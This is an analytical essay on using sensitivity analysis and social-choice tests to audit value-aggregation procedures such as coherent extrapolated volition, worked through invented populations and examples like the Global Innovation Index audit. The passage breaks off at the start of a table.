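# Sensitivity analysis as an audit of value-aggregation outcomes

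## Value aggregation and the choices its designers must make

Value aggregation turns many people's values or preferences into one collective outcome. Elections do this with ballots, public bodies with consultations, and AI developers with ratings and survey answers. Before the procedure can run, its designers must decide who takes part, how much each person counts, and what happens when people disagree. An outsider can audit those decisions with a sensitivity analysis. The outsider changes the decisions, reruns the procedure, measures how much the outcome changes, and checks whether the designers' original choices produce an outcome unusually favorable to the designers.

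Some of these decisions look purely technical. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026) proposes a way to build stakeholders' views into transplant policy. The method estimates how much weight each stakeholder gives each feature of an outcome, rescales everyone's weights to a common size, and takes the plain average. The paper notes that other rules would also work, including ones designed for fairness, and that averaging requires a common scale, which can be chosen in more than one way.

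That scale can decide the result. Suppose, with invented criteria and numbers, that one stakeholder cares only about urgency and another cares equally about urgency and expected survival. If each person's weights must sum to one, urgency counts three times as much as survival in the average. If each person's weights must instead have the same Euclidean length (the square root of the sum of their squares), as in the paper, urgency counts only about 2.4 times as much, because that scale gives more total weight to someone who cares about several things. An outcome that scores 1 on urgency and 0 on survival then beats one that scores 0 on urgency and 2.7 on survival under the first scale, but loses to it under the second, even though the stakeholders' priorities are the same in both cases.

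*Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) lists equal weighting, weighting by population, consensus, random choice and several other aggregation rules, and treats each as expressing a different moral priority. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2025) adds that different methods will plausibly benefit different stakeholders. Kevin Baum and Slavkovik observe in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment* that work on aligning AI with human values often aggregates people's views only implicitly, so designers do not always state which rule they have picked, or even that they have picked one.

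### Coherent extrapolated volition

The most far-reaching proposal of this kind is coherent extrapolated volition (CEV). Yudkowsky (2004) suggested that a very powerful AI should act on what humanity would want if people were better informed and more reflective, to the extent that those wishes agree.

Yudkowsky explains what he means by "volition" with an example. Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, not knowing that the diamond is in box B. Fred's decision is box A, but his volition is box B, because he would have asked for it had he known. CEV extends this reasoning from one missing fact to a whole person. The AI would model what people would wish if they "knew more, thought faster", were more like the people they hope to be, and had grown up together. It would then act only where the results cohere. Coherence depends on how strong and clear a preference is as well as how many people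 hold it, so a mild and confused preference held by 60% of humanity might lose to a strong and clear one held by 10%.

Yudkowsky meant CEV as a starting procedure, not a permanent government. It would first work out what procedure humanity would prefer, and could then rewrite or replace itself. He wanted this design to keep humans safe, leave room for moral growth, and avoid making the programmers' mistakes permanent. He also wanted it to prevent a small team from hijacking humanity's future and to give people living now no reason to fight over who programs the AI.

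Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, Yudkowsky's own later account, calls CEV too difficult a goal for anyone's first advanced AI and suggests that a project might agree to attempt it second. *Positive Alignment* (2026) counts CEV among its precursors but does not assume that human flourishing leads to a single coherent endpoint. CEV is still a good case for studying an audit because it makes explicit choices that designers of smaller systems also make.

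### Four parameters

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom described CEV as a bare schematic with "a number of free parameters". The first he named was the extrapolation base, which determines whose volitions are included. Elsewhere in the book he mentioned how much agreement the AI needs before it acts, how easily a majority can overrule a minority, and what sort of society the imagined, wiser people grow up in. Seth Baum (2020), of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, grouped these choices under standing (whose views count), measurement (how to identify those views) and aggregation (how to combine them), and concluded that society has no single aggregate ethical view for an AI to discover.

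A parameter, then, is a choice the designers must make before the procedure can run. Four of them carry most of the argument, and the procedure can take the form

F(values; inclusion, weights, distance, default).

The terms before the semicolon are information about people, and the designers choose the terms after it. A configuration is one way of filling all four places, and the declared configuration is the one the designers say they will use.

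The **inclusion** rule determines whose values enter the aggregation. The obvious candidates are all living people, or only those who contributed to the project. Arbital favours all living people. It argues against including other mammals from the start because doing so could be a mistake, because humans' improved wishes would correct the omission if it were wrong, and because one can care about animals without giving their strange preferences a vote. Arbital admits that the same arguments would let the contributors leave out the rest of humanity. The difference is that other people can object, withdraw their support or resent being ruled, while animals cannot. That reason has more to do with keeping the peace than with who deserves a say. Bostrom guessed that borderline cases such as foetuses might matter little to the result because they are few compared with the adult population, but this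 claim about sensitivity is untested. He was more worried about animals and digital minds, whose protection the included humans might block.

**Weighting** settles how much each included person's values count. Equal weights are the usual presumption, but Bostrom discussed giving extra weight to people who helped the project succeed, as an incentive, and warned that the result might then only approximate humanity's volition. Arbital proposes a separate extrapolation of the contributors alone, weighted by some mixture of what they did and what one could reasonably have expected of them. This extrapolation could accept or reject everyone else's result but not edit it. A reader's comment on the same page lists alternatives: weight by present influence in the world, equal weight for every human who has ever lived, and weight for future generations. The commenter also argues that keeping the peace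 is a reason against equal weights, because they would sharply cut the influence of almost every researcher, investor and regulator involved.

The third parameter, **extrapolation distance**, is how far the values used depart from what the person wants now and would readily accept. Yudkowsky distinguished three lengths. At short distance, you would agree as soon as someone explained the wish to you, as Fred would about the boxes. At medium distance, the wish would seem obvious in hindsight, but only after long education and argument. Yudkowsky's example is a Fred who wants to kill Steve, believes he is protecting others, and would be horrified at the idea if his hatred faded. At long distance, your present self would find the wish incomprehensible. Yudkowsky would give distant wishes less weight than near ones, especially when they require action rather than restraint.

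**The default** is the outcome that stands, or the baseline from which people bargain, when there is not enough agreement. If humanity's wishes prove too chaotic to extrapolate, Yudkowsky wants the attempt to fail visibly and safely, by shutting down if necessary. Where disagreement is only local, Arbital proposes that the AI leave the matter alone, so it would stop people being killed but not decide which pizza toppings are best. A third option is bargaining, in which each person's extrapolated wishes get limited influence, applied mostly to the issues that person would care about most. A few committed defenders of animals could then prevail over a largely indifferent majority. These forms of caution are not equivalent, since shutting down leaves the world as it is, which is a better result for people who are doing well in it.

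The list omits Bostrom's imagined society and the scale in the transplant example, although the scale works as a hidden form of weighting. Even without them, two options each for inclusion and weighting and three each for distance and default give 36 configurations. F(values; all living people, equal weights, medium distance, leave alone) is close to what Yudkowsky and Arbital describe. F(values; contributors only, weights by contribution, short distance, shut down) uses the same information about the same world but might yield a very different result.

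### Why builders fall under suspicion

Yudkowsky insisted that programmers "do not deserve, a priori, to cast a vote larger than anyone else", but he conceded that a vote is the least of their influence. Someone has to write the first definition of volition, and a machine that improves that definition will use it to judge what counts as an improvement. "The decision to hand decisions to humanity is still a decision," Yudkowsky wrote, and the programmers' choices will make huge differences whether they like it or not. Part of his reply was that accidents make huge differences too, such as a bird singing outside the programmers' window. Unlike the bird, however, a programmer may have a stake in the result and may be able to guess how a parameter will affect it.

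Designers can choose how far to extrapolate people's values based on the outcome they expect, as one of Yudkowsky's own thought experiments shows. It imagines al-Qaeda programmers who are careful, able and sincerely afraid of getting things wrong. They recommend including the whole world, since they cannot expect an outsider to extrapolate only Muslims. They also recommend extrapolating to medium distance, overriding muddled short-distance objections, because they think that is far enough for everyone to come round to Islam. An observer who saw only the finished design would find a neutral-sounding rule about depth of reflection, with no mention of Islam. Yudkowsky uses the story to show that people with opposed values might agree on CEV.

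Yudkowsky uses "gerrymandering" to mean deliberately searching through acceptable solutions for one that suits you especially well. He allows the programmers about three tries if the first fails, which he counts as 1.6 bits of influence over the future (the base-two logarithm of three), and warns strongly against trying sixteen, which would be four bits. By that measure, a team that could foresee the results of all 36 configurations and chose its favourite would exercise about 5.2 bits of influence. He does permit a small automatic search that varies how far to extrapolate and tries two orders of evaluation, provided it looks only for a coherent answer and stops at the first adequate one.

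Seth Baum's *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics* (2024) is a "red teaming" exercise that looks for ways to bias the result of value aggregation. According to a summary from Baum's institute, GCRI, standing, measurement and aggregation are all open to manipulation. Computer models used in policy attract similar suspicion. In a 2010 presentation, the European Commission's Joint Research Centre remarked that stakeholders and the media tend to expect modellers to play uncertainty up or down as convenient, and proposed sensitivity analysis as a way to scrutinise the models.

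Yudkowsky's essay contains an early form of the same remedy. Yudkowsky writes that different reasonable starting definitions of volition might lead to different final ones, or might all converge on essentially the same endpoint. A CEV might therefore survey the possible starting designs, and the final designs they lead to, to see whether one obviously stands out as best. If they converge, it hardly matters who chose the starting design. If they instead lead to several endpoints, each satisfactory by its own standard, Yudkowsky's answer is "okay. Whatever", so long as humanity ends up somewhere nice to live.

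Yudkowsky would have the CEV itself survey where different starting points lead. That is a sensible way to address whether the future will be good, but it doesn't settle who benefits most. Two outcomes can both be pleasant for everyone and still differ greatly in whose projects get the resources, so a builder who knows which starting point leads to which outcome has good reason to care about the difference. The programmers will also have chosen the starting point of the CEV that does the survey. In an audit, outsiders do the survey, and they examine who gains as well as which design is best.

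### How much the outcome varies, and why

Auditors need both uncertainty analysis, which measures how much the result varies across configurations, and sensitivity analysis, which identifies the choice that causes the variation. The two are easily confused. Under the definition used in the Joint Research Centre's *Global Sensitivity Analysis*, sensitivity analysis divides the uncertainty in a model's output among the uncertain inputs. *Sensitivity Analysis*, an online guide, writes the model as y = g(x), where x is the list of inputs. In an audit, F replaces g, people's values stay fixed, and the inputs under study are the four parameters.

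A hypothetical case shows why both are necessary. Of 100 people, ten built the system and contributed equally. Eight of those ten support plan A, as do 27 of the other 90. The outcome is the share of total weight behind plan A, and distance and default stay constant.

| | All living people | Contributors only |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 35% | 80% |
| Weights by contribution | 80% | 80% |

In the uncertainty analysis, support for plan A is either 35% or 80%, depending on who is counted and how they are weighted, even though nobody's opinion of the plan changes. It is harder to identify which choice causes the difference, because the effect of one depends on the other. With equal weights, switching from counting everyone to counting only contributors moves the result by 45 points. With weights based on contribution, the same switch changes nothing, since people who contributed nothing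 already have no weight. Builders could therefore declare that they include every living person, weight by contribution, and give up no influence. An auditor who started from that configuration and varied one choice at a time would find that the choice of whom to include has no effect. The Joint Research Centre complains that most published sensitivity analyses are local or one-at-a-time analyses like this.

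*A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) grants that no aggregation rule removes ethical judgement. It suggests treating a decision as robust if the options rank much the same across all plausible weights, and as openly contested if they do not. This works if people can agree on which weights are plausible, but the builders will have their own views about that.

Nobody can fill in such a table for CEV, because nobody has run CEV. *Position* (2026), which argues for holding AI to a minimum standard of accuracy, honesty and competence, objects that CEV requires solving the whole problem of extrapolation, and contrasts its output with things people can check today. The evidence therefore comes from substitutes. Theorems show which changes a test could ever detect, but not how large those changes would be in practice. Thought experiments can expose a dangerous default but can't show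 how often it would do harm. When researchers recount real votes and ratings under different rules, the disagreements are real, but the wishes are the ones people expressed, at what Yudkowsky calls "ground zero", with no extrapolation. Deliberation studies move people slightly beyond that point by giving them information and time to talk. Audits of deployed systems come closest to testing the suspicion about builders, since the designers had something to gain. Experiments that give many analysts the same data show how much results can vary when nobody is trying to rig them.

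## Formal theory: what swapping people's places can and cannot reveal

An outsider who doubts that a procedure treats people alike can swap two people's places, run the procedure again, and check that the outcome stays the same. Social choice theory, the mathematical study of how groups turn individual preferences into collective decisions, has used conditions of this kind since the 1950s. They detect changes to some of the four parameters but none to others. What they detect depends heavily on what the two people trade.

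### Anonymity, neutrality and May's theorem

Suppose that n people choose between options x and y. Each person's vote v is 1 for x, −1 for y or 0 for indifference, and a rule f turns the list of votes into a group decision on the same scale, where 0 is a tie. The rule is anonymous if putting the votes in a different order never changes the decision:

f(v₁, …, vₙ) = f(v_σ(1), …, v_σ(n)) for every reordering σ.

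It is neutral if reversing every vote always reverses the decision:

f(−v₁, …, −vₙ) = −f(v₁, …, vₙ).

Anonymity requires a rule to treat all people equally, and neutrality requires the same for options. May (1952), in *A Set of Independent Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Simple Majority Decision*, proved that simple majority is the only rule that satisfies both conditions and two others. One is that the rule gives exactly one answer for every list of votes. The other is positive responsiveness, which means that if x is winning or tied and somebody changes their vote in favour of x, x must win.

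Hansen (2009), in *Kenneth O. May*, sets out the short proof in steps. Anonymity means that only the number of votes of each kind can matter. Suppose x and y have equally many votes and x wins. If every vote is reversed, neutrality requires y to win. But the counts are the same as before, so anonymity requires x to win again. This is a contradiction, so x and y must tie. By positive responsiveness, one more vote for x then breaks the tie in x's favor, and further votes for x cannot undo the win. Neutrality gives the same result for y.

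Hansen also lists, for each condition, a rule that breaks it and keeps the other three. Two of these rules are simple versions of parameters under audit, namely unequal weighting and a default. Counting one person's vote twice breaks only anonymity (equal treatment of people), and requiring a two-thirds majority for x breaks only neutrality (equal treatment of options). A test for unequal weighting therefore can't detect a default, and vice versa. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* adds that a default is sometimes justified, as when a jury presumes innocence.

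May's theorem covers only two options. As Kenneth Arrow objected, many methods meet the same conditions when there are more, including plurality voting and adding up ranks. *An extension of May's Theorem to three alternatives* (2023) narrows the possible methods to versions of Minimax, which picks the option whose worst head-to-head defeat is smallest, but only by adding a condition that limits the effect of spoilers. A designer choosing among more than two options can therefore treat all people and all options alike and still be left with several rules that produce different winners.

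The definitions also extend from votes to numerical judgements. Dietrich and List (2026), in *Collective intelligence through aggregation*, find that averaging these judgements satisfies both anonymity and a pairwise form of neutrality. If each person's support for an option is a number v from 0 to 1, and F is the group's average, then reversing everyone's view turns each v into 1 − v, and a neutral procedure must turn F into 1 − F.

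### Three things people can trade

Each person comes to the procedure with a name, a set of values, and attributes such as a job, an address or a credential. "Trading places" can mean exchanging any of these.

The weakest test swaps only people's names and keeps each person's values and attributes together, so the input describes the same people under different labels. *Multi-Profile Welfarism* (Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson, 2004) uses a weak anonymity condition of this sort, in a model that records each person's utility and other information about them. Such a condition lets a procedure give extra consideration to hard-working people, provided that anyone equally hard-working would get it. The principle is reasonable, but almost any procedure can pass the test, because only a rule that mentions particular people by name would fail.

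A stronger test swaps two people's values while keeping their attributes fixed. This tests for anonymity in May's sense. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024) describes the swap as two voters exchanging ballots before submitting them, and notes that anonymity rules out all weighted voting as well as dictatorship.

The third test exchanges the values of someone the procedure counts with those of someone it leaves out. May's condition does not cover this exchange, because theorists define an aggregation rule for a fixed set of people. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, majority rule among two people is a different mathematical object from majority rule among three. *Formalizing May's Theorem* (2022), a computer-checked version of the proof, contains one lemma showing that the count stays the same when two voters on the list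 being counted swap votes, and another showing the same for two voters off the list. Only a swap between someone on the list and someone off it can change the count.

### An invented population

In an invented example, a procedure averages 100 people's support for option A. Ten are allies of the builders and support A at 0.9. Sixty others support it at 0.4, and 30 in remote places support it at 0.2. With equal weights, the outcome is (10 × 0.9 + 60 × 0.4 + 30 × 0.2) / 100, or 0.39.

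The builders would like a higher number and could get one in several ways. They could give double weight to anyone with a credential that only the allies hold. They could drop the remote people, perhaps because surveying them is expensive. Or they could extrapolate everyone's values by a rule that leaves 0.9 unchanged but raises 0.4 to 0.6 and 0.2 to 0.3.

| Configuration | Outcome | After swapping names only | After swapping the values of an ally and one of the 60 | After swapping the values of one of the 60 and a remote person |
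|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights, everyone included | 0.390 | 0.390 | 0.390 | 0.390 |
| Double weight for the credential | 0.436 | 0.436 | 0.432 | 0.436 |
| Remote people dropped | 0.471 | 0.471 | 0.471 | 0.469 |
| Values extrapolated | 0.540 | 0.540 | 0.540 | 0.540 |

All four configurations pass the name swap. The credential does the work that a list of the allies' names would do, without naming anybody.

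Swapping the values of an ally and an ordinary person reveals the ally's double weight. Before the swap, the weighted sum of support is 48 and the weights add up to 110, so the outcome is 0.436. When the ally takes on the value 0.4 and the ordinary person takes on 0.9, the ally's position still counts twice, so the sum falls to 47.5 and the outcome to 0.432. The same swap changes nothing when the builders have dropped the remote people, because the ally and the ordinary person are both included and count equally. Only a swap between an included person and an excluded one reveals the exclusion. If one of the 60 ordinary people trades a value of 0.4 for a remote person's 0.2, the average of the remaining 70 people falls from 0.471 to 0.469.

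These movements are tiny and can be hard to distinguish from the variation in AI systems that give slightly different answers each time they run. An auditor can produce larger movements by swapping groups. If all ten allies exchange values with ten of the 60, the double-weighted outcome falls from 0.436 to 0.391. If ten of the 60 exchange values with ten remote people, the outcome without the remote people falls from 0.471 to 0.443.

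### Passing too easily

*AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues, 2026) treats an AI system as a black box that takes a question and the stated preferences of n stakeholders and returns an answer. It points out that a system that ignores all the stakeholders satisfies anonymity. A procedure in which the builders simply imposed A would therefore pass every test in the table above, so an auditor should first check that changing people's values can change the outcome.

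Builders can also restrict which voters may swap ballots. *Grading and Ranking Large number of candidates* (2023) distinguishes ordinary anonymity, under which two voters may swap ballots only if they have the same voting rights, from strong anonymity, which treats all voters alike regardless of their rights. If the builders say that the credential confers a different voting right and accept only ordinary anonymity, allies swap only with allies and the double weight passes the test. The auditor has to insist on strong anonymity or get the builders to defend the credential itself.

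A third problem is that anonymity must hold for every possible set of opinions, but a test covers only some of them. Suppose the procedure takes the median instead of the average. With equal weights, the median of the invented population is 0.4. It stays at 0.4 when the allies' weight is doubled, and swapping an ally's values with anyone else's doesn't change it, so swaps don't reveal the unequal weights. They would do so only if opinion were divided closely enough for the extra weight to shift the median.

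The remedy is to test many sets of opinions and count the failures. *Designing Rules to Pick a Rule* (2025) does this for monotonicity, the condition that extra support for an option should not hurt it. The experiment takes the winning option, has a random share of the voters (between 20% and 80%) move it up their rankings, and records how often its position changes. Bachmann and colleagues recommend similar counts for AI systems because they consider such systems too complex and too random for perfect guarantees. They develop the idea for participation, the condition that stating your preferences should never leave you with a worse answer than staying silent. An auditor could count failed value swaps in the same way, though the result would depend heavily on which opinions were tested.

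### Failing innocently

A failed swap shows that the procedure treats two people differently, but not that anybody rigged it. AI developers may have decent reasons to weight evaluators unequally. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* suggests that some evaluators are more experienced, and that others influence one another and so shouldn't count as fully independent. In that case, the failed swap only confirms the weights the developers have already declared, and the remaining question is whether those weights are justified.

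A voting rule can fail May's anonymity condition even though no voter has a special position. Bartholdi, Hann-Caruthers and colleagues (2018), in *Equitable Voting Rules*, describe nine voters in three counties of three. Each county elects a representative by majority, and the representatives then vote. Voters 1 to 5 favour A and voters 6 to 9 favour B, so A carries the first two counties and wins. If voters 5 and 9 exchange votes, B carries the second and third counties and wins. The rule fails anonymity because the winner changes although A still has five supporters out of nine. Yet nobody would rather be voter 5 than voter 9 before knowing how the others will vote, because all the counties are alike and so are all the places within a county.

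Bartholdi and colleagues turn this intuition into a weaker standard. A rule is equitable if, for any two voters, some reshuffling of the whole electorate puts the first in the second's place and never changes any result. In the county example, exchanging two entire counties meets this standard. Under the double weights in the invented population, no reshuffling that moves an ally into an ordinary slot preserves every result. An auditor can therefore tell the two kinds of failure apart by looking for a larger exchange that makes the same move as the small one but preserves every result.

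Equal roles offer limited protection, though, against a designer who knows who will fill them. If 100 people sit in a 10 by 10 grid, a rule could let a unanimous row together with a unanimous column decide the outcome, with majority rule otherwise. This rule is equitable because everyone belongs to one row and one column, but a designer who assigns the seats needs only 19 supporters to control the outcome. Bartholdi and colleagues prove that equitable rules with deciding groups of about 2√n people exist for every population size n, and that no equitable rule lets a group smaller than √n decide. In an electorate of 140 million, √n is nearly 12,000 people.

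The seating plan matters because the allies act together. Bartholdi and colleagues also study a stricter condition, under which every group of k voters has the same joint role. The county rule fails this condition for pairs, since no reshuffling that preserves every outcome sends two voters from the same county to different counties. For almost every population size, requiring the condition for pairs restores May's conclusion that majority is the only neutral and positively responsive rule.

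Some failures are unavoidable, because a procedure that must always produce a single winner may be unable to treat all voters and all options alike. *An Axiomatic Theory of Tie-Breaking* (2026) reports a 1983 theorem by Hervé Moulin that, for n voters who rank m options, an anonymous and neutral rule that never ties exists only if n shares no factor greater than 1 with any whole number from 2 to m. No such rule exists for 100 voters choosing between two or more options, because 100 is even. With 101 voters, one exists for up to 100 options, because 101 is prime. The designers of a procedure for 100 people therefore have to break ties by favouring some voters or options, and the auditor needs to find out which.

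Dhar, Mittal and Thomas (2026), in *Existence of Fair Resolute Voting Rules*, propose requiring equal influence instead of anonymity as a fallback for such cases. They measure influence with two standard indices. The Shapley-Shubik index is the chance that a given voter turns a coalition into a winning one when voters join it one at a time in random order. The Banzhaf index is the chance that adding the voter to a random set of the other voters turns that set into a winning coalition. A tie-free rule for two options with equal Shapley-Shubik indices exists for every population larger than one except the powers of two. With equal Banzhaf indices, it exists for every size except 2, 4 and 8. So 100 people can have a rule that never ties and gives them all equal influence, even though it can't be anonymous.

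An auditor can also use these indices to measure how serious unequal weights are. In one of the paper's examples, voter a wins with the support of any one of the other voters, b, c and d, who can win without a only if all three agree. This happens when a has two votes and the others have one each. The Shapley-Shubik index gives a an influence of 1/2 and the others 1/6 each, while the Banzhaf index gives a 3/4 and the others 1/4 each. On both indices, a has three times the influence of each other voter, with only twice the votes. A modest-looking weight that a builder discloses may therefore understate the difference in influence.

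### Extrapolation and defaults

The extrapolated configuration passed every swap in the table because it applies the same rule to everyone. The procedure turns 0.4 into 0.6 for anyone who holds that value, so it makes no difference which 60 people hold it. Yet this change raised the outcome more than either of the other two, because it moved 90 people closer to the allies without moving the allies. That pattern could mean that the builders chose the distance to suit themselves, or that the allies already knew what everyone else would come to learn. If extrapolation treated people differently, for example by educating only the remote people, a swap of values could expose it, but builders who want to avoid detection have no reason to treat people differently.

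Swaps fail to reveal a default for a different reason. Suppose A stands unless average support for B reaches two thirds. Average support for B is 1 − 0.39, or 0.61, so A stands even though B has more support. Swapping values between people doesn't change the average, so A stands after every swap. The same would be true of many bargaining baselines. *Robust Voting under Uncertainty* (2025) gives a more limited example, in which the default applies only when votes are tied. Majority rule with a casting vote for one member violates anonymity, but majority rule that keeps the status quo after a tie, as legislatures do, satisfies it. Both rules give somebody an advantage, but the second favors whoever prefers the status quo without having to name them.

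A neutrality test reveals the default. If everyone's view is reversed, the allies support A at 0.1, the 60 at 0.6 and the remote people at 0.8. Average support is then 0.61 for A and 0.39 for B. A neutral procedure that chose A before would now choose B, but this one chooses A again.

Extrapolation also fails the neutrality test. It gave A an outcome of 0.54 before the reversal, so a neutral procedure would have to give 0.46 after it. Because extrapolation turns 0.4 into 0.6, it would have to turn 0.6 into 0.4 to be neutral for every set of opinions. People who started out more favourable to A than others would then end up less favourable than them. Any extrapolation that avoids this must leave the 60 and the remote people at 0.6 or more after the reversal. That puts the outcome at 0.54 or higher, so A comes out ahead whichever way opinion starts.

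Failing this test is not evidence of bias, because honest extrapolation fails it too. Yudkowsky's Fred wants the diamond, which is in box B, so an honest procedure gives him B whichever box he asks for. A neutral procedure would have had to give him A if he had asked for B. Learning moves people towards some options and away from others, so an extrapolation that was indifferent between options would reflect no learning. A fairer test would move the diamond as well as reversing the request. An honest procedure should then choose the box with the diamond, while one that merely prefers the label "B" would not. This is easy with boxes, but with a religion or a political system, nobody knows how to exchange all the relevant facts while leaving the options otherwise intact.

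AI developers already use a method whose result stays the same when people swap places but depends on a choice about the options. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, and developers train a scoring model on the comparisons and then use its scores to train the AI. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) explains that this approach treats the people who compare answers as interchangeable and hides how it settles their disagreements. Under ideal conditions, the model ranks answers by their Borda score, which is the chance that a randomly chosen person prefers the answer to a randomly drawn alternative. The ranking therefore depends on the distribution chosen for those alternatives.

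In another invented case, 60% of people rank three answers x, y, z, and 40% rank them y, z, x. If the alternatives are only x and y, x scores higher. If each of the three answers supplies a third of the alternatives, y scores higher. Counting a comparison of an answer with itself as a half, y overtakes x once z supplies more than a fifth of the alternatives. People's preferences and their equal weights stay the same throughout. The choice of alternatives is not one of the four parameters, but as with extrapolation, no test that only moves people around can detect its effect.

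### One outcome, many configurations

An auditor who can't rerun the procedure at all is in a much weaker position. Suppose the builders of the invented system publish an outcome of 0.54. They could have reached it solely by extrapolating what people would think after reflection. They could also have left out the 30 remote people and given each ally a weight of 2⅓ (a weight of 2 gives 0.525), or kept everyone and given each ally a weight of about 5.2. The auditor can't tell from the published number which they did.

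In general, a single outcome cannot show whether a rule is anonymous. *Classification Aggregation with Multiple Memberships* (2026), which studies how groups sort objects into categories, contains two rules that produce the same outcome from the same opinions, though only one is anonymous. Finding weights that fit an outcome also proves little. *Fair Classification and Social Welfare* (2019) shows how to start from an allocation and solve backwards for the weights on people's welfare that would support it. *Welfare as a Guiding Principle for Machine Learning* (2025) similarly proposes working out what conception of social welfare a given policy is maximising, to check whether the policy achieves its stated goals. In the invented population, every outcome from 0.2 to 0.9 fits some set of weights, so an auditor who solves backwards from an outcome in that range will always find an answer, even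 if the builders never changed the weights.

More decisions give the auditor more to work with. Pardeshi, Procaccia and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Social Welfare Functions*, study how to recover a policymaker's rule from many past choices. Given two people, for instance, one policy might give them utilities of 3 and 0 and another might give them 1 each. A policymaker who adds up utilities prefers the first, and one who looks after the worst-off person prefers the second. Their method covers a whole family of rules, each of the form

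M = (w₁u₁ᵖ + … + w_d u_dᵖ)^(1/p),

where u₁ to u_d are the utilities of d people, the weights w add up to 1, and p sets how much the rule favours the worst off. At p = 1 it is a weighted sum, and as p falls without limit it approaches the minimum. If the auditor knows the weights, the number of comparisons needed grows only with log d. If the weights are unknown, it grows with d log d. Going from 100 people to 8 billion then multiplies the requirement by about 400 million, so an auditor of a system for all humanity would have to lump people into groups. The results also assume that the auditor knows each person's utilities. With extrapolated values, those utilities are themselves a product of the builders' choices.

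An auditor who can alter the inputs can learn much more by designing test cases, such as one where everyone agrees. If all 100 people support A at 0.4, every weighted average gives 0.4, whatever the weights and whoever is missing, while the extrapolating procedure gives 0.6. The test therefore separates the effect of extrapolation from those of weighting and inclusion. By repeating it with other values, the auditor could map the whole extrapolation rule. This would show how far the procedure shifts people's support, but not whether their support would shift that far on reflection.

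Input tests also cannot show which instructions the builders wrote when different instructions would produce the same result for every input. In the earlier example of plan A, counting the contributors equally and counting everyone by contribution always give the same result, because the ten contributors gave equal amounts. For trained AI systems, even confirming that a system follows its declared rule is an unsolved problem. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) includes the question of whether anyone can certify, after training, that an alignment procedure follows its chosen aggregation principle under realistic conditions.

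With the fullest access, the auditor can change the parameters while holding people's values fixed. The auditor can then measure the size of each effect directly, although dividing the variation among several parameters that change together takes a separate calculation. The table shows what each level of access reveals in the invented population when the builders have changed only one parameter.

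| Parameter | Outcome only | Reruns with altered inputs | Reruns with altered parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inclusion | Cannot be identified | Swapping values across the boundary exposes it (0.471 to 0.469) | Restoring the remote people lowers the outcome from 0.471 to 0.390 |
| Weighting | Cannot be identified | Swapping an ally's values with another person's exposes it (0.436 to 0.432) | Equal weights lower the outcome from 0.436 to 0.390 |
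| Extrapolation distance | Cannot be identified | Passes every swap of people; unanimous inputs show how far values move (0.4 to 0.6), but not whether the movement is honest | Removing extrapolation lowers the outcome from 0.540 to 0.390, but the right distance remains a matter of judgement |
| Default | Cannot be identified | Passes every swap of people; reversing everyone's view exposes it (A stands both times) | Making B the default changes the decision from A to B |

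## Computation: varying all the choices together

Changing one parameter at a time can miss effects that appear only when two change together, as in the plan A example. An auditor who can rerun the procedure should therefore vary the parameters jointly:

1. List the parameters the builders had to set.
2. Choose a range of alternatives for each parameter and give reasons for it.
3. Combine the alternatives into configurations, and take all of them or a random sample.
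4. Rerun the procedure under each configuration, keeping people's values the same.
5. Calculate how much of the variation in the outcome comes from each parameter.
6. Find where the declared configuration falls among the results.

According to the online guide *Sensitivity Analysis*, the result of a sensitivity analysis depends on what the analyst decides along the way, so nobody can simply "run" one.

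### Audits of country rankings

Statisticians already use joint variation to test composite indicators, which merge many measurements of a country into a single score. Much like the designers of a value-aggregation procedure, the designers of these indicators decide what to include, how much each part counts and how to combine the parts. Critics often doubt that the resulting rankings are robust enough to support the policy messages attached to them. In *Uncertainty and sensitivity analysis techniques as tools for the quality assessment*, Saisana, Saltelli and Tarantola (2005) applied uncertainty and sensitivity analysis to the United Nations' technology achievement index. They examined how reliable countries' positions are, and how far the tests make an index more transparent and its policy conclusions easier to defend. They proposed running the tests while the designers are still building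 the index.

Twenty years later, Lagüera González, Ravanos and colleagues (2025) cited that study as one of the precedents for the method they used in *Joint Research Centre (JRC) statistical audit of the 2025 Global Innovation Index*. The index ranks 139 economies on 78 indicators, grouped into seven pillars. It is the average of an input score, based on five pillars, and an output score, based on the other two.

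The auditors varied the pillar weights, the treatment of missing data and the averaging formula together. Each input pillar could carry between 10% and 30% of the input score, and each output pillar between 40% and 60% of the output score. These ranges were meant to be wide enough for a meaningful test while respecting the designers' principle that inputs and outputs count equally. The auditors either left gaps in the data, as the designers do, or filled them by one of two methods. They combined the pillars with either the usual average or a geometric average, which makes it harder for a country to offset weakness in one pillar with strength in another. They ran 5,000 simulations, each with a random combination of these choices.

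Every published rank fell within the 90% interval of that economy's simulated ranks. For 85 of the 139 economies, the interval was less than ten places wide, so the published rank is a fair guide to how the economy compares with others. The interval was more than 20 places wide for seven economies, including Brunei Darussalam, which ranked 88th with an interval of 33 places, so its exact rank gives little information about how it compares with others.

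The audit is less informative about which choices cause this variation. To investigate that, the auditors kept the weights at the designers' values and changed only the treatment of missing data and the averaging formula. Botswana was the only economy whose overall rank moved by more than 20 places. Because the weights were fixed, we can't tell how much of the variation comes from them, which would matter to anyone who suspected the designers of favouring a particular country.

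These audits show that outsiders can vary a real procedure's design choices together and see where the published result falls among the alternatives. They can't show how a value-aggregation procedure would behave, because an index has nothing equivalent to extrapolation or a default. The designers also cooperated with the auditors, inviting them for the fifteenth year running and adopting some of their suggestions before calculating the final ranks. The builders of a value-aggregation procedure may be less helpful if they are under suspicion.

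### Dividing up the variation

The invented population from the previous section (10 allies who support option A at 0.9, 60 other people at 0.4 and 30 remote people at 0.2) is small enough that the result of every combination of choices can be calculated. The builders can include everyone or drop the remote people, weight everyone equally or count the allies double, and use people's present values or extrapolate them by the earlier rule. These three choices give eight configurations.

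| Inclusion | Weights | Present values | Extrapolated values |
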